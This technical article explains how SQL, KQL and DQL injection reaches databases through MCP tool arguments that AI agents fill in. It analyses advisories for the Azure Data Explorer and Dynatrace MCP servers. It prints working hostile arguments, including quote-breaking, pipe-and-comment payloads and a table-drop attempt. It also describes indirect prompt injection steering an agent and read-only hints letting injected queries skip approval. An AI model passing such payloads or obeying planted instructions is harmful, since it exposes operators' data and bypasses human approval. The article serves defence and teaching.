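# Query and shell injection through the tool parameters that AI agents fill in

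## How a tool argument becomes part of a query

Query injection is a software flaw in which a database engine or shell treats input data as instructions. The best-known form affects SQL, the language of most relational databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and now rare on websites. AI agents have created a new way for injection to happen. An agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call and writes the inputs for each call. A tool might search a database, filter a log or run a program. If a tool pastes an input into the text of a query or command, an input meant to be a customer's name or a file path can add operators that change what runs.

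A tool parameter is a named input that a tool declares, and an argument is the value that the model supplies for it in one call. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. An MCP client is the part of the agent's software that carries messages between the model and the server.

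### One tool call from start to end

Take a small MCP server with one tool, which looks up a stock by its ticker symbol. Its developer writes an ordinary Python function:

```python
@mcp.tool
def get_stock(symbol: str):
    """Look up a stock by its ticker symbol"""
    sql = "SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = '%s'" % symbol
    return cur.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

The first line comes from FastMCP, a Python framework for building such servers. According to *MCP Tools*, an Elastic Security Labs guide by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, FastMCP generates the tool's input schema from the function's parameters. The schema is a machine-readable description of what the tool accepts. Here it contains one property, `symbol`, with `"type": "string"`, because the developer wrote `str`.

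When the agent starts work, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives the name, description and schema of each tool. A user then asks how Red Hat's shares are doing. The client passes this question to the model along with the list of tools, and the model replies with a request to call `get_stock`. Some clients pause at this point and ask the user to approve the call. The client then sends the server a message whose core looks like this:

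```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_stock",
    "arguments": { "symbol": "RHAT" }
  }
}
```

The server's handler, the function above, takes the argument from the message and substitutes it for `%s`. Building a query or command by pasting a variable's content into a string is called interpolation. The handler then passes the finished text to `cur.execute`, which is the sink, the call that executes the text. The database engine parses the text, runs it and returns rows. The rows go back through the client to the model, which writes an answer for the user.

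Before interpolation, the argument is a string in a JSON field, and any JSON parser can find where it begins and ends, whatever characters it contains. Interpolation removes those boundaries, so the database engine receives a single piece of text and has only SQL's syntax rules to separate the developer's part from the argument.

### The same argument, pasted and bound

For the argument `RHAT`, the finished query is what the developer had in mind:

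```sql
SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = 'RHAT'
```

The query line in `get_stock` comes from Python's documentation for its SQLite module, which prints it as a warning. The documentation supplies the input `' OR TRUE; --` and shows the text that results:

```sql
SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = '' OR TRUE; --'
```

The input's first character closes the quotation mark that the developer opened, so the comparison is with an empty string. `OR TRUE` then makes the condition true for every row. The semicolon ends the statement, and the two hyphens turn the developer's leftover quotation mark into a comment. The query now returns the whole table. *Improve sqlite3 injection attack example* (Jia, Gerlach and Aasland, 2022) added this demonstration to the documentation, which had previously shown only the harmless `RHAT` beside a warning and a link to a comic strip.

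The repair changes two lines:

```python
sql = "SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = ?"
cur.execute(sql, (symbol,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder, and the database driver now sends the argument separately from the query text, as a bound parameter. An interface that works this way is called a parameterised interface, and the database engine never parses the data sent through it as query text.

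This works because the database parses the query before attaching the value. PostgreSQL's *Overview* of its network protocol describes two ways to run a command. In the simple one, the client program sends a single string, which the database parses and immediately executes. In the extended one, a parse step turns the text, placeholders included, into a prepared statement, a bind step attaches the values, and an execute step runs the result. What the query compares, which table it reads and where it ends are all fixed before the bind step, so a quotation mark in the value can't change them. With the hostile argument above, the database searches for a stock whose symbol is literally `' OR TRUE; --`, finds none and returns no rows.

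### Value, name and structure positions

Binding would be the whole answer if every argument stood where a piece of data belongs. Many tools take a table name, a field to filter on or a sort order, and placeholders do not work there. PostgreSQL's manual has a compact illustration, a statement in which the same word appears four times:

```sql
INSERT INTO foo (foo) VALUES (foo(foo));
```

In SQL's grammar, the first `foo` must be a table, the second a column and the third a function. Only the fourth can be a variable that holds data. According to the same manual, substitution inserts data values and cannot change which database objects a command refers to. SQLite has an equivalent rule that a parameter may replace a literal, meaning a value written out in the query. The restriction exists because an engine needs the table's name before it can check a query's meaning or plan how to run it.

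It helps to sort the places where an argument can land into three positions. A value position is one where the grammar expects a piece of data, such as a string or a number. A name position calls for an identifier, such as a table, column, label or field name. In a structure position, the input decides operators, keywords, clauses or the whole query. A fuller version of the lookup tool, in which the caller also picks a table and a sort order, has one of each:

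```python
TABLES = {"stocks": "stocks", "funds": "funds"}
ORDERS = {"rising": "ASC", "falling": "DESC"}

sql = (f"SELECT * FROM {TABLES[table]} WHERE symbol = ? "
       f"ORDER BY price {ORDERS[order]}")
cur.execute(sql, (symbol,))
```

This code still uses interpolation twice, but it is safe because the argument `table` only selects an entry from a dictionary that the developer wrote, and the query uses the text of that entry. Any input that isn't in the dictionary raises an error before the code builds a query. A fixed set of permitted inputs like this is called an allowlist. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on application security, recommends this mapping in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* for table and column names that have to come from input. For sort order, it suggests converting the input to a true-or-false value and letting the code choose between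 `ASC` and `DESC`.

A tool for exploring an unfamiliar database may have to accept any table that exists, so its developer cannot list the allowed names in advance. The alternative to an allowlist is an escaping function, which rewrites or quotes input so that one particular grammar reads it as a single value or name. In PostgreSQL, `quote_ident` puts names in double quotation marks and `quote_literal` puts strings in single ones, and each escapes any special characters inside. The two functions are not interchangeable, because PostgreSQL reads text in double quotation marks as a name and text in single ones as a string. The PostgreSQL manual also warns developers against devising their own quoting. For example, PostgreSQL accepts `$$` as an alternative quotation mark, but a query that wraps input in a pair of them breaks if the input itself contains `$$`. Any other delimiter of that kind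 has the same weakness.

OWASP's guide, by contrast, strongly discourages escaping as a general defence because it depends heavily on the particular database and cannot guarantee protection in every situation. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because OWASP objects to escaping all user input instead of binding it. That objection is sound for values, since binding them avoids escaping mistakes altogether. Names cannot be bound, so the database's own quoting function is a reasonable second choice after an allowlist. However, `quote_ident` only ensures that the engine treats `salaries` as one name, and doesn't check whether the caller should be able to read that table.

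Bound parameters normally cover only values. Names need quoting or an allowlist, and the server's own code must choose the query's structure. Some values can't be bound either. PostgreSQL accepts parameters only in `SELECT`, `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `MERGE` commands and in certain commands that contain one of these. In other statements, a developer has to insert even plain data as text, and only correct quoting keeps the parser from treating that data as SQL.

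Some tools, called raw-query tools, are designed to run whatever query the agent writes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, includes an example named `execute_sql`, with a parameter described as "The SQL query to execute". The developer writes no query text for an argument to break out of, so neither binding nor quoting applies. Protection has to come from the database account's permissions or from a check on the whole query.

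### What a schema restricts

Every MCP tool declares a schema, but the declaration `"type": "string"` doesn't prevent injection. It excludes numbers and lists while allowing any sequence of characters, including quotation marks, semicolons and entire SQL statements. The hostile input to `get_stock` is therefore valid. The parameter's name and description guide the model towards sending a ticker symbol, but a validator does not enforce them.

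If a validator enforces an integer type, an attacker can supply only digits and a minus sign, which rules out quotation marks, spaces and keywords. An enumeration is an allowlist, since it lists the permitted strings in the schema. OWASP says that input is safe to use in a query once the code has converted it to a number, date, boolean or enumerated type. Checks on free text are weaker because they have to allow some characters that are also SQL syntax. A rule for surnames, for example, has to accept O'Brien, whose apostrophe is also SQL's quotation mark. OWASP cautions that validated data is not necessarily safe to paste into a query.

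The server has to enforce the schema. A client may check arguments before sending them, but an attacker can write a client that skips the check. Python doesn't enforce type annotations such as `int` when a program runs, so a framework or the developer's own code has to reject invalid arguments. The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification required servers to "Validate all tool inputs", and the current version uses the same words. A server can technically meet this requirement by checking only that an argument is a string. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, reports that some servers omit rigorous validation and join raw, model-generated parameters into SQL queries or calls such as `os.system`, which runs a shell command.

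Refusing an argument does little to hinder an agent's legitimate work. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers should report invalid input as an error that the model can read, so that the model can correct the argument and try again. A developer who worries that a strict allowlist will make a tool brittle can put the permitted names in the error message.

### Where hostile arguments come from

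The simplest source is a user who types the hostile text into a chat and asks the agent to look it up.

A second source is text that the agent has read. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions when the model reads it. In the indirect form that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker leaves the instructions in a web page, email, document or code repository that the agent will later open, without sending the model anything directly. The user asks for something harmless, and the model fills in the tool argument with text that the attacker wrote.

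The third source is an attacker who calls the tool directly, without going through a model. An MCP server may run remotely and accept requests over HTTP. If its authorisation is weak or missing, an attacker can send it a `tools/call` message with any argument. A dishonest account holder or someone with a stolen login can do the same.

Last, the model can make a mistake. Suppose a user asks about McDonald's, and the model puts the company's name in the `symbol` field instead of its ticker. The finished query contains `'McDonald's'`, the apostrophe closes the string early, and the engine reports a syntax error. This is the same flaw an attacker would exploit. The model may respond by doubling the apostrophe, which is correct SQL, and then the query runs and the developer never learns of the problem.

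A server cannot tell these four cases apart, because each arrives as the same `tools/call` message, with no field that records whether a phrase came from the user, a web page or the model. The message can include the client's name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) notes that these are self-reported, that the protocol does not verify them, and that nobody should rely on them for security decisions. The server also cannot use earlier traffic as evidence of good faith, because the current version of the protocol requires it to treat every request independently. Authentication can identify the calling account but not who composed the argument, since an honest user's agent may be carrying an attacker's text. Approval prompts help somewhat when the client shows the full argument and a person reads it, but Beretta and colleagues observe that users now often accept tool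 calls wholesale. A direct caller never sees a prompt. The handler therefore has to be safe for any argument that its schema allows.

### How the flaw differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection often delivers the hostile argument, but it is a separate flaw from query injection. It happens when the model reads its input, while query injection happens at the line of server code that builds the string. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) surveys attacks on web applications that include language models and similarly finds that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the underlying vulnerability.

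The distinction matters because SQL injection is much easier to fix than prompt injection. David C argues that a language model has no internal separation between instructions and data, and only predicts what comes next in a run of text. Training and filters can make prompt injection harder, but he thinks it may never be fully fixed. SQL does separate instructions from data, and parameterised queries enforce that separation. Once `get_stock` binds its argument, no input can rewrite the query, even if an attacker fully controls the model.

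David C advises designers to assume that a successful prompt injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Repairing the server limits what the attacker can do with that access. An attacker who controls the argument can rewrite the condition in the pasted query and perhaps reach other tables that the database account can read, but can use the bound query only to look up stocks one symbol at a time. Even that may be too much if some rows are confidential. OWASP points out that an attacker can also replace a valid value with another valid value that the caller has no right to use. Binding doesn't prevent this, so the system also needs access checks on each request and a database account with few privileges.

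## KQL table names in the Azure Data Explorer server

Azure Data Explorer is Microsoft's cloud database for logs, metrics and other telemetry. It runs on the Kusto engine and uses the Kusto Query Language (KQL). In March 2026, a security advisory reported that three tools in adx-mcp-server, a community-built MCP server for this database, inserted the caller's table name directly into KQL. Because a table name is an identifier rather than a value, replacing it with a placeholder is not enough to fix the flaw.

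### The parts of a KQL query

Most queries start with a table and pass its rows through a series of stages:

```kusto
StormEvents
| where State == "FLORIDA"
| count      // how many rows are left
```

`StormEvents` is a table of weather records in Microsoft's sample database. Each pipe passes the rows to the next stage. Here `where` keeps the rows for Florida, and `count` returns how many there are. Two slashes start a comment that runs to the end of the line, and a semicolon separates statements. Microsoft defines a Kusto query as a read-only request, so no combination of stages can change or delete data.

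Changes to the database go through management commands, which have their own syntax. For example, `.create table` makes a table and `.drop table` deletes one. Other commands only read information, such as `.show tables`, which lists the database's tables. Every management command begins with a dot, which no query may do. Microsoft describes this rule as a security measure because it prevents anyone from embedding a command inside a query.

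### Three tools that paste the name

The flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2026-33980. Its advisory, which appears in a database of flaws in open-source packages as OSV's *GHSA-vphc-468g-8rfp* (2026), gives it a severity score of 8.3 out of 10. The three tools are `get_table_schema`, which lists a table's columns and their types, `sample_table_data`, which returns some random rows, and `get_table_details`, which reports figures such as the row count. Each builds its text in one line:

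```python
# get_table_schema
query = f"{table_name} | getschema"

# sample_table_data
query = f"{table_name} | sample {sample_size}"

# get_table_details
query = f".show table {table_name} details"
```

The `f` before each string tells Python to replace the variable names in braces with their values. The first two lines produce queries and the third produces a management command. None of the handlers checks `table_name` first, and its declared type is `str`, so any text passes. A caller can therefore run their own queries through these three lookup tools. This matters even though the server also has a raw-query tool, `execute_query`, because a client may require the user's approval for that tool but run the lookup tools automatically.

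`sample_size` goes into the second query the same way as `table_name`, but its declared type is `int`, which keeps out pipes and comments as long as the framework enforces the type. The handler should also set an upper limit on the value to protect the server's memory and the agent's context, but this limit doesn't prevent injection.

### The schema lookup example

For a table called `users`, `get_table_schema` builds this query:

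```kusto
users | getschema
```

The advisory's hostile argument is `sensitive_data | project Secret, Password | take 100 //`, which turns the query into this:

```kusto
sensitive_data | project Secret, Password | take 100 // | getschema
```

The argument starts with an ordinary table name, `sensitive_data`. The first pipe ends the table reference and starts a new stage, where `project` keeps two columns. The second pipe starts another stage, where `take 100` returns up to 100 rows. The two slashes then comment out the developer's own stage, `| getschema`.

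Those slashes stop `getschema` from running, so the query returns the secrets themselves. Without them, `getschema` would run last and return only the names and types of the two columns.

The rest of the handler doesn't detect the change. It passes the reply to a shared function that turns whatever columns come back into a list of dictionaries, according to the server's code on the *adx-mcp-server* page of Glama, a directory of MCP servers. So the agent receives passwords from a tool that should only describe a table's columns.

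A filter that refuses arguments containing a pipe or two slashes would stop this example but still leave the caller some control over the query. According to Microsoft, a query can name a table in another database if the account has access to it. Such a reference needs parentheses and quotation marks but no pipe, so it would pass the filter and let the caller query a database other than the one the tool's operator configured.

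### Would the destructive example work?

The advisory's second example targets `get_table_details`. The argument consists of `users details`, a line break and `.drop table critical_data`. Interpolation produces two lines:

```kusto
.show table users details
.drop table critical_data details
```

The advisory presents this as a way to delete the table `critical_data`. Microsoft's documentation makes that doubtful.

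Kusto receives queries and management commands at different endpoints, which are web addresses on the same service. Microsoft's *Query/management HTTP request* lists `/v1/rest/query` and `/v2/rest/query` for queries and `/v1/rest/mgmt` for commands. Both kinds of request carry the whole text in a single field named `csl`. The MCP server calls `client.execute`, a general-purpose function in Microsoft's Python library that chooses the endpoint. The function strips any surrounding white space, then sends the text to the management endpoint if it begins with a dot and to a query endpoint otherwise. The destructive example begins with `.show`, so both of its lines go to the management endpoint in one request.

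A request can combine a management command with a query or another command only in certain forms, and Microsoft's overview of management commands describes two. A query can follow a command, after a pipe or a semicolon, and work on its output. Alternatively, the marker `<|` can feed the result of a query or a `.show` command into a management command. Neither form allows an unrelated second command on a new line. A Microsoft blog post, *Azure Data Explorer functions and control commands*, states explicitly that commands cannot be "chained together", because the dot must be the first character of the request.

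In the advisory's example, the dot before `drop` comes in the middle of the request, and the developer's word `details` is left at the end of the drop command. The request would most likely cause a syntax error and leave both tables intact. The advisory has no evidence that the command would work, because its demonstration code only builds the two tool calls as Python dictionaries and never connects to a database.

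The advisory's broader claim, that the flaw exposes management commands, is more convincing for the other two tools, `get_table_schema` and `sample_table_data`. Both put the argument at the start of the text, so whoever controls it also chooses the first character of the request. If that character is a dot, `client.execute` sends the text to the management endpoint. The developer's leftover `| getschema` does not necessarily make the command fail, because the documentation allows a pipe after a command. Which commands would succeed depends on the permissions of the server's account. This route justifies the severity score's high rating for damage to data better than the advisory's own example does.

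### What Kusto offers instead of pasting

Kusto has a parameterised interface. The query text declares its parameters at the start, and their values travel in a different part of the request:

```json
{
  "db": "Samples",
  "csl": "declare query_parameters(place:string); StormEvents | where State == place | count",
  "properties": { "Parameters": { "place": "FLORIDA" } }
}
```

Kusto parses each value according to its declared type, so a pipe inside `place` is only a character in a string. Microsoft recommends this mechanism for any application that combines user input with a query, to protect against the Kusto equivalent of SQL injection.

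A declared parameter must have a scalar type, such as a string, a number or a date. Like a SQL placeholder, it can replace the value `"FLORIDA"` in the query above but cannot directly replace the table name `StormEvents`.

The function `table()` closes that gap by taking a name as a string and returning the table with that name, so `table("StormEvents") | count` gives the same answer as `StormEvents | count`. The name must be constant at the point of the call, so it can't vary from row to row, but it can be a declared parameter. Together, `table()` and declared parameters let a caller supply a table's name without the engine parsing that name as query text, which ordinary SQL placeholders can't do.

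If no table has the name passed to `table()`, Kusto looks for a stored function (KQL saved in the database) with that name, according to Microsoft's *table()* documentation. It returns the function's output, provided that the function takes no arguments and returns a table. A caller could run a stored function this way through a tool meant only for tables, unless the handler checks the name first.

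Kusto also lets a query quote a table name, as `['entity-name']` or `["entity-name"]`, and requires this if the name contains a dash or a space or is also a KQL keyword. The brackets and quotation marks do not escape anything inside them. If code pastes in a name that contains a matching quotation mark and bracket, the quoting ends early, just as a stray apostrophe ended the SQL string in `get_stock`. Microsoft's *Entity names* permits only letters, digits, underscores, spaces, dots and dashes in the names that users choose, so a handler can easily prevent this by refusing all other characters, without rejecting any legitimate table name.

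Management commands have fewer protections. A parameter declaration is a query statement, and Microsoft's overview specifies that query statements cannot come before a command. A command must also start with a dot, so a declaration cannot precede it. `table()` is part of the query language too, so it cannot supply the name in `.show table ... details`. The remaining option is to insert the name in brackets, after a check strict enough to make that safe.

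To limit the damage if such a check fails, a client can add the header `x-ms-readonly` to its requests, which makes Kusto run them in read-only mode. All three lookup tools could send this header, since none of them needs to write data. It would stop an injected drop command but not the first example, which only reads data.

### A corrected handler

The server already has most of what a better check needs. Another of its tools, `list_tables`, runs `.show tables` and returns the names of the tables in the configured database. The same command can supply an allowlist that stays up to date without the developer having to maintain it:

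```python
from azure.kusto.data import ClientRequestProperties

def require_table(client, table_name: str) -> str:
    result = client.execute_mgmt(
        config.database, ".show tables | project TableName")
    names = {row["TableName"] for row in format_query_results(result)}
    if table_name not in names:
        raise ValueError("No such table. Call list_tables for valid names.")
    return table_name

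@mcp.tool
async def get_table_schema(table_name: str):
    """List the columns of one table"""
    client = get_kusto_client()
    props = ClientRequestProperties()
    props.set_parameter("t", require_table(client, table_name))
    query = "declare query_parameters(t:string); table(t) | getschema"
    result = client.execute_query(config.database, query, props)
    return format_query_results(result)

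@mcp.tool
async def get_table_details(table_name: str):
    """Report the size of one table"""
    client = get_kusto_client()
    name = require_table(client, table_name)
    command = f".show table ['{name}'] details"
    result = client.execute_mgmt(config.database, command)
    return format_query_results(result)
```

`require_table` checks the argument for an exact match in the complete list of table names, which suits Kusto because its table names are case-sensitive. Neither of the advisory's hostile arguments is a table name, so the function raises an error before the handler builds any query text. The error message refers the agent to `list_tables`. The check also excludes stored functions and tables in other databases.

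In `get_table_schema`, the query text is now the same for every caller. The code passes the table name as the parameter `t`, using the `set_parameter` method described in Microsoft's *Client request properties*. The list check and the parameter deliberately provide overlapping protection. If a later developer removes the check to save a request, a malicious argument still reaches Kusto as a single string. `table()` then looks for a table or function with that whole string as its name, finds neither and reports an error.

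The handler calls `execute_query` instead of `execute`, so the developer chooses the endpoint and the first character of the text no longer determines it. A management command that got into this query would go to the query endpoint. Similarly, `get_table_details` calls `execute_mgmt` because its text should always be a management command.

`get_table_details` still uses interpolation, which would be dangerous with an unchecked name. It is safe here because the name must match a table name that Kusto has already accepted, and Kusto's naming rules don't allow quotation marks or square brackets. The brackets around the interpolated name are needed for legitimate names that contain a dash or a space, which the original code would have handled badly.

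For `sample_table_data`, the developer can copy the repaired schema query and replace its last stage with `| sample {sample_size}`. `sample_size` can still be pasted into the query text because it is type-checked as an integer.

The list check adds a request to each call. A server with heavy traffic could keep the list in memory for a minute or so, but it would then refuse new tables until the next refresh.

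Even the corrected server gives every caller access to every table in the configured database. If `sensitive_data` is one of them, `sample_table_data` returns rows from it, as its developer intended. An operator who wants to keep some tables away from the agent needs either a shorter, fixed allowlist or a database account that cannot read those tables. The account is the better option because it also restricts `execute_query`.

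### The patch and the missing release

The official record, CVE Program's *CVE-2026-33980* (2026), lists commit `0abe0ee` as the patch but does not describe the change. Its description gives the vulnerable versions as those up to 0.1.1, while its machine-readable field gives them as those up to 1.1.0. The second figure is almost certainly right, because the package's release history contains no version 0.1.1. An operator who runs 1.1.0 and reads only the description could wrongly conclude that their version is safe.

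The patch does not seem to have reached a packaged release, at least in the first months after the disclosure. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2327* (2026), an entry from the Python community's advisory database, dates from 13 July 2026, more than three months after the disclosure. It lists all ten releases up to 1.1.0 as affected and gives no fixed version. Version 1.1.0 was also still the current download on the package's page in Python's public index, PyPI's *MCP server for Azure Data Explorer integration*. An operator who installed or upgraded the package from PyPI at that time would have received the vulnerable code. To get the patch, they had to install from the source repository, at the patching commit or a later one.

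## DQL filters and time ranges in the Dynatrace server

Dynatrace sells a platform for monitoring servers and applications. Its query language, DQL, uses the same pipes and comment slashes as KQL. In July 2026, advisory GHSA-pqh8-p93p-2rx7 reported injection flaws in Dynatrace's MCP server. These flaws involve arguments that are values (a quoted identifier, a list of search terms and a length of time), whereas the Azure server's flaw involved table names.

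The full advisory, on the security company Corgea's site, is titled *@dynatrace-oss/dynatrace-mcp-server has a DQL injection* and lists seven vulnerable lines in five files. The server uses Zod, a TypeScript schema library, to declare the affected parameters as plain strings or lists of strings, with no pattern restricting their content.

### A quoted identifier: `clusterId`

One tool fetches events from a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containerised software. Two arguments identify the cluster, and TypeScript substitutes them where `${...}` appears:

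```typescript
`| filter k8s.cluster.uid == "${clusterId}" or dt.entity.kubernetes_cluster == "${kubernetesEntityId}"`
```

With the advisory's hostile `clusterId`, which is `x" or 1==1 //`, the finished line becomes:

```dql
| filter k8s.cluster.uid == "x" or 1==1 //" or dt.entity.kubernetes_cluster == ""
```

The argument's quotation mark closes the string, and `1==1` is true for every record, so the filter lets through events from every cluster. The second comparison follows an `or`, so it could only have let more records through, although the advisory describes it as a guard that the comment removes. The slashes are needed to comment out the developer's leftover quotation mark, which would otherwise cause a syntax error.

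The repair is to escape the string. According to Dynatrace's *DQL data types*, a double-quoted string can contain a double quotation mark if a backslash comes before it. The backslash therefore needs escaping too, or an argument ending in one would cancel the developer's closing quotation mark. Fluffydoom, in *Escaping *, wildcard in a DQL Metrics Dashbaord*, a post on Dynatrace's user forum, quotes an error message that confirms the rule: a literal backslash has to be doubled. A short function covers both characters:

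```typescript
const dqlString = (s: string) =>
  '"' + s.replace(/[\\"]/g, "\\$&") + '"';
```

It puts a backslash before each backslash or double quotation mark and adds the outer quotation marks, which the developer then removes from the template. The hostile argument now stays inside its string:

```dql
| filter k8s.cluster.uid == "x\" or 1==1 //" or dt.entity.kubernetes_cluster == ""
```

DQL looks for a cluster with that identifier and finds none. DQL also has triple-quoted strings, which need no escaping inside, but they are a poor substitute for escaping because an argument that contains three quotation marks ends the string early. PostgreSQL's `$$` quoting has the same weakness.

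Kubernetes identifiers of this kind are UUIDs, so the schema can require that format as well. An agent that sends a cluster's name by mistake would then get a useful error instead of an empty result.

### A list of search terms: `entityNames`

The tool `find_entity_by_name` looks up services, hosts and other monitored things. It accepts several names and joins them with the separator `*" OR "*`, whose quotation marks close one search term and open the next. For the names `cart` and `checkout`, the query is:

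```dql
smartscapeNodes "*" | search "*cart*" OR "*checkout*" | fields id, name, type
```

Smartscape is Dynatrace's map of monitored entities, and the asterisks around each name are wildcards. The advisory's hostile list has a single element, `svc" | fields id, name, tags //`, which produces:

```dql
smartscapeNodes "*" | search "*svc" | fields id, name, tags //*" | fields id, name, type
```

The injected `fields` stage replaces the developer's. According to the advisory, the tool then returns whatever fields the attacker requests, but the server's code on Glama makes that doubtful. The handler discards any record that lacks an ID, a type or a name, and the injected stage removes the type, so the agent would receive a message that the tool found zero entities.

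An argument that kept the type would work better, because the handler prints each entity's tags if the query returns them. The only other fields it prints are the name, type and ID. This limit is a weak barrier, because a DQL `fields` stage can calculate a value and store it under any name, including one that the handler prints.

Escaping has to happen before the join. If the developer escaped the joined string, the function would also escape the quotation marks in the separator, and a search for two names would become a search for one long, meaningless name. The repaired code adds the wildcards to each name, escapes the result and only then joins the list:

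```typescript
const terms = entityNames.map(n => dqlString(`*${n}*`)).join(" OR ");
const query = `smartscapeNodes "*" | search ${terms} | fields id, name, type`;
```

A caller can still send an asterisk as a name and match everything, though this doesn't change the query's structure. According to the error message in Fluffydoom's post, DQL has no escape sequence for an asterisk, so a developer who wants to prevent such broad searches has to reject the character.

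The second vulnerable line in this file begins with `fetch ${entityType}`, and its search terms need the same treatment. `entityType` can stay as it is because the tool has no parameter of that name and the server's own code sets it.

### A bare duration: `timeframe`

Four tools let the caller choose how far back to search. Two of them gained the option in version 1.2.0, according to the changelog in Glama's *@dynatrace-oss/dynatrace-mcp-server*. With the default of `24h`, the query in `list_problems` starts like this:

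```dql
fetch dt.davis.problems, from: now()-24h, to: now()
```

The advisory's hostile argument is `30d, to: now() | fieldsAdd internal_secret //`. It changes the query's first line to:

```dql
fetch dt.davis.problems, from: now()-30d, to: now() | fieldsAdd internal_secret //, to: now()
```

The argument completes the time range and then adds a stage to the query. The slashes comment out only the rest of their line, not the rest of the query as the advisory says. In the advisory's printout, the developer's filter that removes duplicate problems is on the next line, so it still runs. The handler also prints a fixed set of details about each problem, which doesn't include `internal_secret`. Still, the example proves that a caller can add stages through a parameter meant for a duration.

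`dqlString` can't repair this parameter. The hostile argument contains no quotation marks or backslashes, so the function would have nothing to escape. Its outer quotation marks would also turn an honest `24h` into a string, and DQL is strongly typed and needs a duration there. The developer has to check the whole argument against a strict pattern instead:

```typescript
timeframe: z.string().regex(/^[1-9][0-9]{0,2}[hd]$/).default("24h")
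```

This pattern accepts one to three digits followed by `h` or `d`, the two units in the parameter's description. The `^` and `$` tie it to the start and end of the argument. Without them, the pattern would accept the hostile argument, which contains `30d`.

It would be simpler still to accept the number of hours as an integer and have the code add the `h`. Changing a parameter's type usually breaks existing callers, but an agent reads the current schema before it calls a tool. Limiting the time range is worthwhile in either design because Dynatrace may charge for queries by the amount of data they scan, according to the server's documentation in Glama's *Dynatrace MCP Server*.

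The schema should check `timeframe` because each handler puts it into two queries. `list_problems` inserts it into the query it runs and into a suggested follow-up query, which it returns for the agent to run through `execute_dql`, the server's raw-query tool. `list_vulnerabilities` does the same. Fixing only the function that builds the first query would leave the hostile text in the suggested one.

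### The fix in version 2.1.1

The advisory's entry in GitLab's database, *GHSA-pqh8-p93p-2rx7* (2026), lists every version before 2.1.1 as affected and recommends upgrading. Both copies of the advisory link to the change, pull request 562, but don't describe how it works. A complete fix would need to escape strings on three of the seven lines and check durations on the other four. Applying one escaping function to all seven lines would leave the four durations open to injection.

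Anyone who maintains a modified copy of the server can use the advisory's examples as tests. The handler should either search for the first two arguments as ordinary text or refuse them, and it should always refuse the third. Checking that the finished query is valid DQL is not enough, because injected queries can be valid too. The advisory suggests using the server's own `verify_dql` tool to confirm that a particular attack parses.

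The advisory does not cover a related opening in `list_problems` and `list_vulnerabilities`, which also accept a DQL condition written by the agent in `additionalFilter`. Because this parameter is meant to contain query syntax, neither escaping nor a simple pattern can secure it. Unless the server parses the condition before using it, a caller can probably add pipeline stages there even after the durations are made safe. A stricter design would replace `additionalFilter` with separate parameters for the uses in its description, such as an entity's type, its ID or a tag.

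Dynatrace has since deprecated the server, and version 2.1.2 was the final release. The setup instructions configure clients to fetch the latest version, so most installations should receive the fix when they restart. Users who pinned an older version or installed a downloaded bundle have to upgrade manually. They may prefer to switch to one of the replacements Dynatrace recommends, since nobody will patch any later flaws in this package.

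### What the read-only hint means

The tools `list_problems`, `list_vulnerabilities` and `find_entity_by_name` all have `readOnlyHint: true`, one of several optional annotations a server can use to describe a tool's behaviour to clients. A March blog post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines this hint by whether the tool modifies its environment. The hint does not indicate how much data a tool reads or how sensitive that data is.

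By that definition, the hint is still accurate after an injection. GitLab's severity rating assigns the flaw no effect on data integrity, so the altered query changes nothing. But a read-only tool can still do harm, because the altered query reads more than it should.

Some clients nevertheless use the hint to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. According to the blog post, confirmation prompts are the most common use of annotations, and a client might, for example, skip the prompt for a read-only tool. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this logic in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which treats read-only tools as low risk and may run them without approval.

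The Model Context Protocol specification permits this within limits. It requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the protocol's C# library, states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

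Those rules guard against a server that misdescribes its tools. The Dynatrace server's label was accurate, and a company that already stores its monitoring data with Dynatrace has good reason to trust the publisher. A client that trusts the label could follow the specification and still run an injected query without asking anyone for approval. The blog post acknowledges that hints don't enforce anything and leaves firm guarantees to other controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

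### Minor or serious?

GitLab rates the flaw as medium severity, 4.3 out of 10. The advisory's argument for a low rating is that `execute_dql` already lets the agent run any DQL query with the operator's token. An attacker who controls the agent can make it call `execute_dql` directly, so injecting DQL into `list_problems` exposes no new data. The same argument applies to the Azure server, which also has a raw-query tool, but its flaw scored 8.3.

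The server's code supports the low rating in ways the advisory overlooks. The advisory lists the display limits as something an attacker can bypass, but the handlers apply those limits after the query finishes, so an injected stage can't raise them. Callers don't need injection to raise them anyway, because the limits are parameters. `list_problems`, for example, shows 10 problems by default and up to 5,000 on request. Callers could already choose the time window too.

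The argument for a higher rating is that people approve tools by name and description. A user may reasonably let an agent look up entities without approval but want to review every free-form query. The injection lets a free-form query run under the lookup tool's name. If the log of tool calls omits the arguments, the query would look like a routine lookup there too.

Monitoring data also makes prompt injection easier because it can include text from strangers, such as the contents of a failed web request. An attacker could plant instructions there for an agent investigating the failure. To steal data, the attacker would also need a way to send it out, and the server's Slack and email tools require human approval. Corgea's *@dynatrace-oss/dynatrace-mcp-server's create_dynatrace_notebook missing the human-approval gate* reports that five of the server's six write tools require approval, and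 that the sixth can create documents visible to others in the organisation without it. An agent connected to other servers may have less closely guarded ways to send data.

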